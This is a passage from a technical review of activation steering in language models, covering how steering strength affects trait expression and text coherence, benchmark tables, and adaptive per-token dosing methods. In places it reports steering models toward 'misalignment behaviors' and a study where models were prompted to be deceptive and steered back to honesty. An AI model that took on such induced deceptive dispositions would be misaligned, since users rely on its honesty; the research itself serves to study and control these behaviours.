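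The table compares average trait scores, from 0 to 100, with the scores the same model reached when the researchers simply told it to adopt the behavior.

| Group | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment behaviors | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering gave mixed results on formatting cues. It worked for double spacing, but often did worse than prompting for capital letters. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has, but cannot supply the facts needed to impersonate Marie Curie. This fits well with the hallucination results, where steering scored more than 60 points higher than prompting.

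These scores came with much lower coherence and relevance than prompting produced. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting, while relevance averaged 44.0 under steering and 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. On those averages, much of the steered text would fail a moderate quality floor. But Bas and Novak averaged over all trials and did not report each group's coherence at its own best coefficient, so their results show which behaviors respond to steering but not how wide the usable range is for each.

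The paper's two rankings of behavior types also conflict. In the coefficient experiment, personas and formatting cues reach the highest peaks, while personality traits and misalignment behaviors peak lower and decline earlier. In the comparison with prompting, personality traits score highest. The two experiments may have averaged over different coefficients, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The rankings agree only in placing public figures last.

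This study tested only layer 15 of one model, and that layer may have been a poor choice. On the instruction-tuned version of the same model, Liu and colleagues found that clean control over a sample of five behaviors was strongest at layers 8 to 12, where steering moved 82–89% of choices, compared with less than 30% after layer 14. They built their vectors from different material and measured choices instead of free text, so layer 15 could still be best for the 50 behaviors in this study. It is equally possible that some of the narrow windows would widen a few layers earlier.

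More specific concepts have even narrower windows. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) steered Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B toward 500 concepts, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment". For each concept they tried 14 steering factors, chose the best on one set of instructions and tested it on another. The steering coefficient was the factor times the concept's maximum activation. The table gives averages of the harmonic-mean score described earlier, which combines ratings for the concept, relevance and fluency.

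| Method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |

These averages limit how often steering can have worked at all. The lowest score above zero is 1, for a text rated 1 on all three counts, so an average of 0.322 means that at most 32% of the texts scored above zero, and an average of 0.158 means at most 16% did. At the best of 14 steering factors, more than two thirds of the texts steered with the difference of means still failed completely on at least one count. Many of these concepts have no usable range even under a very lenient floor.

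Xu and colleagues' difference-of-means vectors scored over three times as high on Gemma-2-9B. But even their unsteered model scored higher than the steered model here, so they probably used easier concepts or different settings. Scores from different versions of the benchmark can't be compared directly.

Every increase in the factor lowered the relevance rating, for all methods. Wu and colleagues illustrate both edges with a vector for enjoyable experiences and a request to explain natural selection. At a factor of 0.2, Gemma-2-9B gave an ordinary explanation. At 1.0, it described a meadow of joyful birds and only hinted at the subject. At 1.2, it wrote about picnics and laughter and did not mention natural selection. Even if the window reached all the way from 0.2 to 1.2, the upper edge would be only six times the lower one, and by 1.0 the answer was already poor. (The published ratings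 for the text at 1.2 duplicate those for the text at 0.2 and do not fit it, which looks like a copying error.)

Wu and colleagues also tried clamping, which sets a feature to a fixed value instead of adding a fixed amount. It scored 0.088 on average, against 0.165 for addition. Small and large clamping values had similar effects, both raising the concept rating and lowering relevance. Unlike addition, clamping has no neutral setting, because a value of zero switches the feature off wherever it was active. Its dose-response curve therefore need not start at the model's normal behavior.

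*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) gives the clearest examples of concepts with no usable strength. It tests sparse autoencoder features for 10 niche concepts at seven strengths from 0.4 to 60, using a similar three-part score. Only one concept, references to JSON (a data format), scored above zero at any strength. A second method, HARP, averaged 0.78 out of 2 on the concept part of the score when the best strength was picked for each concept. Its best combined score averaged 0.20, because strengths high enough to produce the concept had begun to damage fluency and relevance.

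An older result looks much more favorable. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) covers 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics, at factors from −20 to 20. For all 29, MMLU accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 and fell steeply outside that range. The researchers called this range a sweet spot and were surprised that every feature shared it. Effects within it could be large. For example, moving a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the selection of anti-abortion answers by 50%.

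The unit probably explains some of the agreement. According to Wu and colleagues, Anthropic expressed the factor as a multiple of each feature's maximum activation, which puts the features on a common scale. MMLU is also a lenient test, since Izawa and colleagues found that scores can stay almost unchanged after the text has become incoherent. The usable range for free text may therefore be narrower than −5 to 5.

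Researchers can often find one range of coefficients that is acceptable for many behaviors, as both Anthropic and Liu and colleagues did. But the best coefficient varies from concept to concept, as it did in *AxBench*, and so does the breaking point, as Bigelow and colleagues found for their five personas.

### Differences between models

*Same recipe, different curves*, a blog post by the practitioner bamdad, argues that the shape of the curve depends on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, a vector for formal language had its largest effect when its length was 4–5.5% of the activation's, and stronger steering reversed the effect as the text degenerated. On Llama-3.1-8B, the effect kept growing until the text became incoherent, and the highest coherent dose was 19.7%, about 3.6 times the top of Qwen's range. On Mistral-7B, the curve was flat.

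The curve was flat because the vector was mostly noise, not because Mistral resisted steering. When bamdad rebuilt the vector from different subsets of the examples, the resulting vectors pointed in inconsistent directions, with cosine similarities of −0.81, −0.29 and 0.69. A sentiment vector built from the same model in the same way was stable (0.95) and worked. Rebuilding a vector from subsets is an easy check, and a flat curve is hard to interpret without it.

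The post deserves little weight as a comparison of models, because it uses only one vector for each combination of model and concept and a crude word-based measure of formality. Stronger evidence weighs against its main claim. In the same Gemma-2 models, Wu and colleagues found that the concept score rose and then fell when they steered the earlier of two layers, but rose almost throughout when they steered the later one. A difference in curve shape between two models may therefore come from the choice of layer.

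Results from Liu and colleagues also don't support the claim that Llama needs several times the dose. In their rescaled units, the positive endpoint is 4.11 for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.39 for Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies could both be right, since one uses the length of the activation as its unit and the other uses the length of the difference between two behaviors. But neither shows that one model family generally has a wider usable range.

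The best depth for steering does vary consistently between model families. In the same seven-model study, the layers with the cleanest control were about 27% of the way through the Llama models and 44–49% of the way through the Gemma models. In the Qwen models, they moved from 41% to 51% as model size increased from 7 to 32 billion parameters. A researcher who copies a layer from one family to another may find a narrow usable range when a wide one exists a few layers away.

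Model size has no consistent effect on the width of the usable range. The rescaled positive endpoint falls slightly with size for Llama and Qwen and rises for Gemma. In Liscio and colleagues' conversations, Llama-3.1-70B lost coherence more gradually than Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 79.3 compared with 28.5 when steered toward security at α = 4. Braun and colleagues also found that larger models lost less quality when writing summaries. Both comparisons use raw coefficients, though, so the same α may have been a smaller dose for the larger model.

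Sweeps on newer and larger open models show the same general pattern. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered layer 32 of Qwen3.6-27B toward honesty and compassion. With uniform steering, which adds the same steering vector at every token, the activations moved steadily further as the coefficient grew. At the higher coefficients, cross-entropy rose and the judge's coherence ratings fell. The answers did not get longer, so the decline could not be detected from their length. The agent traits that Yap tested on a 35-billion-parameter model also had a narrow usable range.

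Experiments on introspection run into the same limits on steering strength. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added vectors for known concepts to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. *Introspection or entropy?*, a post that re-examines the finding in open models, reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. A model that fails to report a concept at one strength may therefore report it at another, so a test at a single strength can't show that the ability is absent.

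### What predicts a wide window

The method used to build a steering vector affects the width of the usable range more than any property of the target behavior that researchers have measured. Of the steering methods Wu and colleagues compared, their trained ReFT-r1 vectors reached the highest concept score at any given level of relevance to the instruction. This is a direct measure of a wider usable range, because it compares the gain in behavior at the same loss of relevance.

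Building the vector from more examples can also widen the usable range. Bas and Novak found that a vector for the vegan persona built from few examples worked best at a low coefficient, while vectors built from more examples kept improving at higher coefficients and broke down later. They plotted this for only one persona, but it should happen because a vector averaged from n examples is the true direction plus noise, and the squared length of the noise shrinks as 1/n. Suppose the true part has length 1 and the noise from 10 examples has a squared length of 3, so the vector has length 2. With 100 examples, the squared length of the noise is 0.3 and the vector has length 1.14. Each unit of α still adds the same amount of the true direction, so the lower edge of the usable range stays where it was. The total length added per unit of α falls by 43%, so if the text breaks at a fixed added length,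 the upper edge rises by a factor of 1.75. The gain would be smaller if random noise does less damage than this assumes, which it may.

In bamdad's experiment, vectors for formal language became stable only when built from nearly all of the 69 example pairs. Vectors built from 70% of the pairs had a cosine similarity of only 0.55 to 0.64 with each other. At 90%, the similarity was 0.97 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.83 on Llama-3.1-8B.

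For sparse autoencoder features, the best known predictor is the output score, which measures how strongly a feature influences what the model writes. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), selecting features by this score nearly tripled their *AxBench* results. The selected features outperformed every other activation steering method at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B and reached 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20. *Steering LLMs?* likewise argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Selection doesn't change any feature's usable range, so the gain comes from avoiding features that have none.

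Several plausible predictors of how well a vector works have failed. Bas and Novak expected vectors to work better when their positive and negative examples differed more. Across the 50 behaviors, the correlation between this separation and the average trait score was −0.045, indistinguishable from zero. They describe the measure sometimes as a difference in activations and sometimes as a difference in trait scores, so it is unclear which one failed. Either way, the measure ignores how much the examples vary among themselves. Bhattarai and Alhanai's signal-to-noise ratio accounts for that variation and did predict steerability, though they tested it on forced choices and did not measure whether quality fell.

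Detection accuracy is also a poor guide to how well a direction steers. Wu and colleagues measured how well each method's direction could tell texts with a concept from texts without it. Linear probes scored 0.940 and the difference of means 0.942, where guessing scores 0.5. As steering vectors, the probes scored 0.098 and the difference of means 0.239. Sparse autoencoder features chosen for detection accuracy steered slightly worse (0.157) than features already labeled with the concept (0.165).

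Feature labels are also unreliable for predicting steering effects, because researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found that a feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the immigration feature changed them by only 3.9%. A researcher who swept only the immigration feature would have found almost no effect at strengths between −5 and 5, and might have concluded that the model's answers on immigration were hard to steer.

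## Why one coefficient gives different doses, and methods that correct for it

A fixed steering coefficient α adds the same vector to every token's activation, but the effect varies by token. The vector turns a short activation further than a long one, and some activations already point partly along it. One value of α can therefore leave some tokens almost unchanged while pushing others past the point where the text breaks down. Several groups have replaced the fixed coefficient with a rule that sets a separate dose for each token, prompt or stage of the answer.

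### How unequal the doses are

The angle calculation used earlier to explain saturation also shows how large this problem is. Suppose the steering vector has length 1 and α = 10. The table covers four tokens whose activations differ in length and in starting cosine with the steering vector.

| Length of activation | Starting cosine | Cosine after adding 10 | α needed for a cosine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
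| 10 | −0.2 | 0.63 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 1.3 |
| 40 | −0.2 | 0.05 | 31 |
| 40 | 0.4 | 0.58 | 5.2 |

The same addition gives these tokens cosines between 0.05 and 0.84. Bringing them all to 0.5 would require coefficients that differ by a factor of about 24.

Activations vary less in length than this, at least in the text a model writes. Aparin and Gaintseva measured the spread in seven models as the standard deviation of the length divided by its mean. For generated tokens, it was 11–21% in the six instruction-tuned models. If the added vector is half as long as the average activation, a spread of 12.5% means that activations one standard deviation shorter and longer than average reach cosines of about 0.50 and 0.41 with the vector. Across all prompt tokens, the spread was 100–479%, partly because the first token in Llama and Qwen models has an unusually long activation. Unequal length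 is therefore mainly a problem when researchers steer the prompt, and unequal starting cosines probably matter more when they steer the answer.

Whole prompts can also need different doses. Golden Gate Claude was an Anthropic demonstration in which the model kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. In an open replication, researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward the Eiffel Tower using one sparse autoencoder feature at layer 15, scaled to length 1. When asked who it was, the model described itself as a large metal structure at α = 8 and wrote repetitive gibberish at α = 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at α = 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at α = 11.

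In a sweep over 50 prompts, steering worked best overall when the added vector was about half as long as a typical activation at that layer, or about twice the feature's highest recorded activation. Anthropic had reported values of 5 to 10 times the maximum for its own model, but on Llama anything above about four times almost always produced gibberish. The good range was narrow, and even at the best strength the average ratings out of 2 were only about 0.75 for the concept, 1.5 for following instructions and 1.0 for fluency. The harmonic mean on 400 other prompts was 0.44, compared with 1.67 when the researchers simply told the model to mention the tower.

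### Equal angles and the role of length

The most direct correction is to compute α for each token from its activation's length and starting cosine, as in the last column of the table. Aparin and Gaintseva used this to separate the effect of an activation's angle from that of its length. They built difference-of-means vectors from 256 pairs of examples for each of their truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment datasets, and steered the same seven models at a layer three quarters of the way through. They compared methods at the same target cosines of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. For methods with one fixed strength, they tuned it until the average cosine matched the target.

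Adding a vector also makes the activation longer. An activation that starts perpendicular to the vector becomes 5% longer at a target cosine of 0.3, 15% longer at 0.5 and 40% longer at 0.7. Rotating the activation without changing its length reaches the same cosine, but shrinks the part that carries the rest of the content, to 71% of its former size at 0.7. To isolate the effect of length, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated every token's activation to the target and then multiplied its length by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. The table compares two of these settings, with perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unsteered value and task gain in percentage points.

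| Target cosine | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Task gain, original length | Task gain, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At a cosine of 0.7, the extra 20% in length cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8 and gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 test splits. Task scores differed by at most 2.5 points across the four lengths. These results support the paper's conclusion that the angle controls the concept and the length affects stability.

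This benefit has little practical use, however, because it appears only after the task gain has fallen from its peak. The model is still broken at that point, with 84 times its normal perplexity. Almost all of the task gain is available at a cosine of 0.3, where the extra length does not affect perplexity.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation with a larger norm can hold more content besides the concept. This can't be the whole explanation, because normalization removes the difference in norm before the next layer processes the activation. A larger activation also outweighs what later layers add to the residual stream, so their errors in response to steering would have less effect. Aparin and Gaintseva didn't test this.

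As mentioned earlier, restoring the original length after adding a fixed αv changed little, but length mattered a great deal when every token had to reach the same cosine. The first token's long activation may explain the difference. A fixed vector barely turns it, whereas a per-token target forces it to the same angle as all the others, and models may rely on that activation staying as it is.

Steering every token equally is not by itself a safe correction. When Aparin and Gaintseva turned every token's activation by the same angle and kept its length, perplexity at high strength was much worse than with a fixed vector. Perplexity also rose by 22–23% when they held the cosine and length constant and turned the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees).

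### Clamping and target projections

For a vector v of length 1, clamping to a value c replaces the fixed α with the gap between c and the activation's current component along v:

h → h + (c − v·h)v

Clamping corrects for different starting amounts of the trait but not for different activation lengths. With c = 8, the two tokens with short activations in the first table would reach cosines of 0.63 and 0.66, and the two with long activations only 0.20 and 0.21. The last token started at a cosine of 0.4, so clamping would weaken the trait in it.

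In the Eiffel Tower experiment, clamping at the strength that had worked best for addition raised the concept rating without lowering the other two ratings. The researchers suggest that clamping prevents overshooting on tokens where earlier text has already activated the feature, or that it counteracts other features that suppress the concept. In *AxBench*, clamping scored about half as well as addition across 500 concepts, so it is probably not better in general.

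Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words rarer, and penalizing words already used also both reduced repetition and improved fluency. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features in four layers barely improved on steering one.

A threshold avoids the problem of weakening tokens that already have enough of the trait. An April 2026 comparison, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested two such methods against a fixed vector on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers gave each model a system prompt that told it to be deceptive or dismissive, then tried to steer it back toward honesty or compassion. They trained a classifier on 50 contrasting scenarios and took its decision boundary, m, as the threshold. Tokens whose component along the vector, ρ, is already above m stay unchanged. Below m, the amount added is:

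target projection: μ₊ + kσ₊ − ρ

mirror projection: 2r(m − ρ)

Here μ₊ and σ₊ are the mean and standard deviation of the component in good examples, and k and r are the strength settings. Target projection moves every token below the threshold to the same place. Mirror projection reflects these tokens across the boundary, so tokens farther below it move farther.

For each method, the researchers chose the setting with the highest trait score among those that kept at least 90% of normal coherence. The table gives the trait score and then coherence, both out of 100, and accuracy on MMLU.

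| Test | No steering | Fixed vector | Target projection | Mirror projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 24, 94 | 75, 89 | 77, 87 | 62, 89 |
| Llama, compassion | 25, 88 | 78, 87 | 75, 91 | 71, 95 |
| Qwen, honesty | 31, 94 | 80, 93 | 66, 92 | 54, 93 |
| Qwen, compassion | 20, 91 | 71, 95 | 77, 95 | 78, 95 |
| Llama MMLU, honesty vector | 82 | about 69 | 66 | 79 |
| Llama MMLU, compassion vector | 82 | about 75 | 78 | 82 |

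The projection methods did not restore the trait better than a fixed vector, and mirror projection was clearly weaker on honesty in both models. Their advantage is on unrelated tasks, where mirror projection lost at most about three points on MMLU. Target projection did worse than the fixed vector under honesty steering because its threshold prevents unneeded corrections only when the activations for ordinary text lie above it. On Llama, those activations lie below or around the honesty boundary, so the method corrected tokens that needed no correction.

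Answers under fixed steering also grew more repetitive over ten-turn conversations with a distressed user. The share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to 18%, while it stayed stable under mirror projection. At α = 4 and above, the fixed compassion vector also lengthened Llama's answers from about 360 to 1,000 tokens. Steering added no measurable computation time, at about 61 milliseconds per token with or without it. Most of the extra work is in setup, because each model needs its own search over layers. The best layer was 26 or 29 of 80 in Llama and 32 of 64 in Qwen.

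### Staying within the range of normal activations

In *In-Distribution Steering*, Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) limit the dose so that steered activations stay within a normal range. They record activations on prompts where the model shows the target behavior and reduce them to the few directions that hold 40% of the variation. They then draw a boundary that contains 95% of these activations, using a distance that allows for more variation in some directions than in others. For each token, they solve a quadratic equation to find the largest α that keeps the steered activation inside the boundary. If no α does, they use the one that brings the activation closest to it. They steer only at layers where the vector separates the two groups of examples well.

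They compared this with fixed coefficients of 1 and 1.5 and with MERA, an earlier adaptive method. MERA is a one-sided clamp that adds just enough of the vector to bring a token up to a threshold. The table averages their free-text results over six models and three datasets. The effect is the share of unwanted answers that steering corrected, and is negative where steering made things worse.

| Method | Effect | Perplexity |
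|---|---|---|
| In-distribution steering | 0.55 | 4.75 |
| Fixed α = 1 | 0.32 | 4.29 |
| Fixed α = 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.57 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.66 |

In-distribution steering had by far the largest effect, with perplexity 11% higher than at α = 1. Much of the gap in effect arises because the dose at α = 1 was too low. On Gemma-2-2B, the average coefficient over all layers and tokens was 0.12–0.33 for the adaptive method and 0.08 for α = 1. On a dataset of harmful requests, where a coefficient of 1 was about right, the fixed vector had nearly the same effect (0.84 against 0.86) and lower perplexity (5.1 against 5.8). Vogels and colleagues tried only two fixed values, so they compared an automatically tuned dose with an untuned one.

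On the same dataset, raising the fixed coefficient from 1 to 1.5 cut the effect on Llama-3.2-1B from 0.73 to 0.05, a drop the adaptive method protects against. MERA did even worse because its threshold came from a spam-detection dataset and did not transfer. On two of the six models it reversed every answer that had been correct, and Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity reached 27.5. An adaptive rule with a badly calibrated threshold can therefore do more damage than a fixed coefficient.

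The method applies the off-manifold account, but its results don't confirm that account. It sets the boundary from the last token of each prompt, while most of the steering happens on generated tokens, whose normal range may differ. A slightly looser boundary also improved the effect in the paper's tests, so the 95% limit is a convention rather than the point where steering stops working.

### Strength scaled by a detector

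Another option is to steer only where the text needs it. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, trained a small classifier at each layer to tell toxic sentences from neutral ones, using 32 of each. Its output g, between 0 and 1, multiplies the dose for each token:

h → h + gαv

Tokens that the classifier scores as toxic get close to the full dose, and neutral ones get almost none. The classifier also works with other steering methods. The comparison with a fixed α was fairer than most because every method had the same limits on quality loss: perplexity on Wikipedia could rise by at most 5%, and MMLU accuracy could fall by at most 3%. Each method used the strength that reduced toxicity most within those limits.

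| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity without steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Difference of means, fixed α | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Difference of means, scaled by detector | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

The detector cut the remaining toxicity by a fifth to two fifths. It requires one additional set of neutral examples and negligible extra computation. If the detector can't separate the groups, the method behaves much like ordinary steering.

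The quality budget covers only text that the detector mostly leaves unsteered. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues used the detector while steering a model away from bananas at twice the normal strength. A story about an old man in a forest continued normally, whereas fixed steering at the normal strength turned it into program code. But on a prompt about a monkey that loves bananas, the difference-of-means vector with the detector produced a string of file names and variables.

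Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, use two such factors. One shrinks the dose for activations that already point the desired way, according to the cosine with the steering direction:

s = 1 / (1 + exp(2κ·cosine))

With κ = 5, chosen here for illustration, the factor is 0.88 at a cosine of −0.2, 0.5 at zero and 0.02 at 0.4. The other factor compares the prompt with the examples used to build the steering direction, and weakens or switches off steering when the prompt resembles none of them. Without this factor, a mathematics question might get a full dose of a truthfulness vector because its activation happens to point the wrong way. Dalili and colleagues report better results than earlier methods in nearly all their tests on four models, with little loss on unrelated tasks. Their method also changes the direction of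 steering for each activation, so the improvement can't be attributed to the dose alone.

### Strength that fades over the answer

Steering can also stop once the answer is under way. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered only the last token of the prompt, or the five tokens starting there, and then let the model continue unsteered. Steering a single token could make a model open with "Sorry" and refuse a harmful request. The effect of a short intervention can also last through a long stretch of mathematical reasoning and change how models format the final answer.

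A shorter intervention needs a larger coefficient. For one attention head, they derived the α on a single token that matches a smaller α on many:

α_one = α_many · (total attention on all steered tokens) / (attention on the one token)

If the steered tokens get 60% of the attention in total and the chosen token gets 3%, the chosen token needs 20 times the coefficient. In a test on OLMo 3 7B, the coefficient from this formula gave the closest match of the strengths tested. The formula doesn't predict text quality or account for how repeated steering changes later activations.

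Across four models and five tasks, steering one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and preserved more accuracy on knowledge or mathematics tests. The comparison on OLMo 3 7B also included a constant α, linear and exponential decay, and two adaptive rules. The constant and decaying versions gave more control than the short interventions in several tests, but none was consistently better on both control and accuracy. A hard cutoff is simpler to set up than gradual decay and performed about as well.

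The comparison probably overstates the advantage of the short interventions. Zhu and Zhu chose α from 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and tenfold steps can easily skip a usable range whose upper limit is only a few times its lower limit. This would affect full steering most, since its usable range is probably narrower. There is still good reason to expect early steering to do less damage, because the risk of derailing the text builds up with every steered token and is far lower over five tokens than over 300.

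### Choosing the strength that remains

All of these methods still require choosing a number, whether a target cosine, a clamping value, a threshold or the α that a detector scales. Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose a two-step rule for a fixed coefficient that works for these settings too. The rule is to find where the output degenerates, then maximize the concept's expression below that point within a set limit on quality loss.

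The order matters because trait scores are unreliable once the text has collapsed. A fluency budget also helps before the text collapses. In Braun and colleagues' readability test, simplicity was as high at α = 1.5 as at α = 0.5, so a search for the highest trait score could pick either, while a fluency budget rules out 1.5.

A token's probability peaks at different values of α for different prompts, so Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend adapting α to the prompt. A single fixed α has to be low enough for the prompts that break first, which underdoses the rest.

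### A wider window or better placement

These methods mostly place each token inside its own window without widening it. The two Eiffel Tower prompts show why this can still help. A fixed α has to lie where the windows of all prompts overlap, and that overlap can be tiny or empty even if every window is reasonably wide. A method that adjusts the dose doesn't need the overlap.

The comparison with a malicious system prompt fits this reading. Its researchers report that fixed steering worsened sharply after small changes in layer or coefficient, while the projection methods worked over a wider range of settings. Part of that wider range is due to units, because raising k or r moved the average activation far less than raising α did. At the best settings, the projection methods combined the trait with coherence no better than fixed steering did for honesty, and only slightly better for compassion.

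Detectors improve the trade-off between the behavior and general ability by not steering unrelated text. This is useful in a deployed model, where most requests have nothing to do with the trait, but it doesn't help a user who wants a strong effect in every sentence.

Widening the window means getting more of the trait from the same token for the same loss of quality. The longer activations in Aparin and Gaintseva's experiment did this slightly, but mainly at strengths where the text was already ruined. Changing the vector has more potential. For example, the trained SPLIT vectors scored much higher than the difference of means on the same benchmark. None of the dose corrections can make up for a vector that points in the wrong direction.
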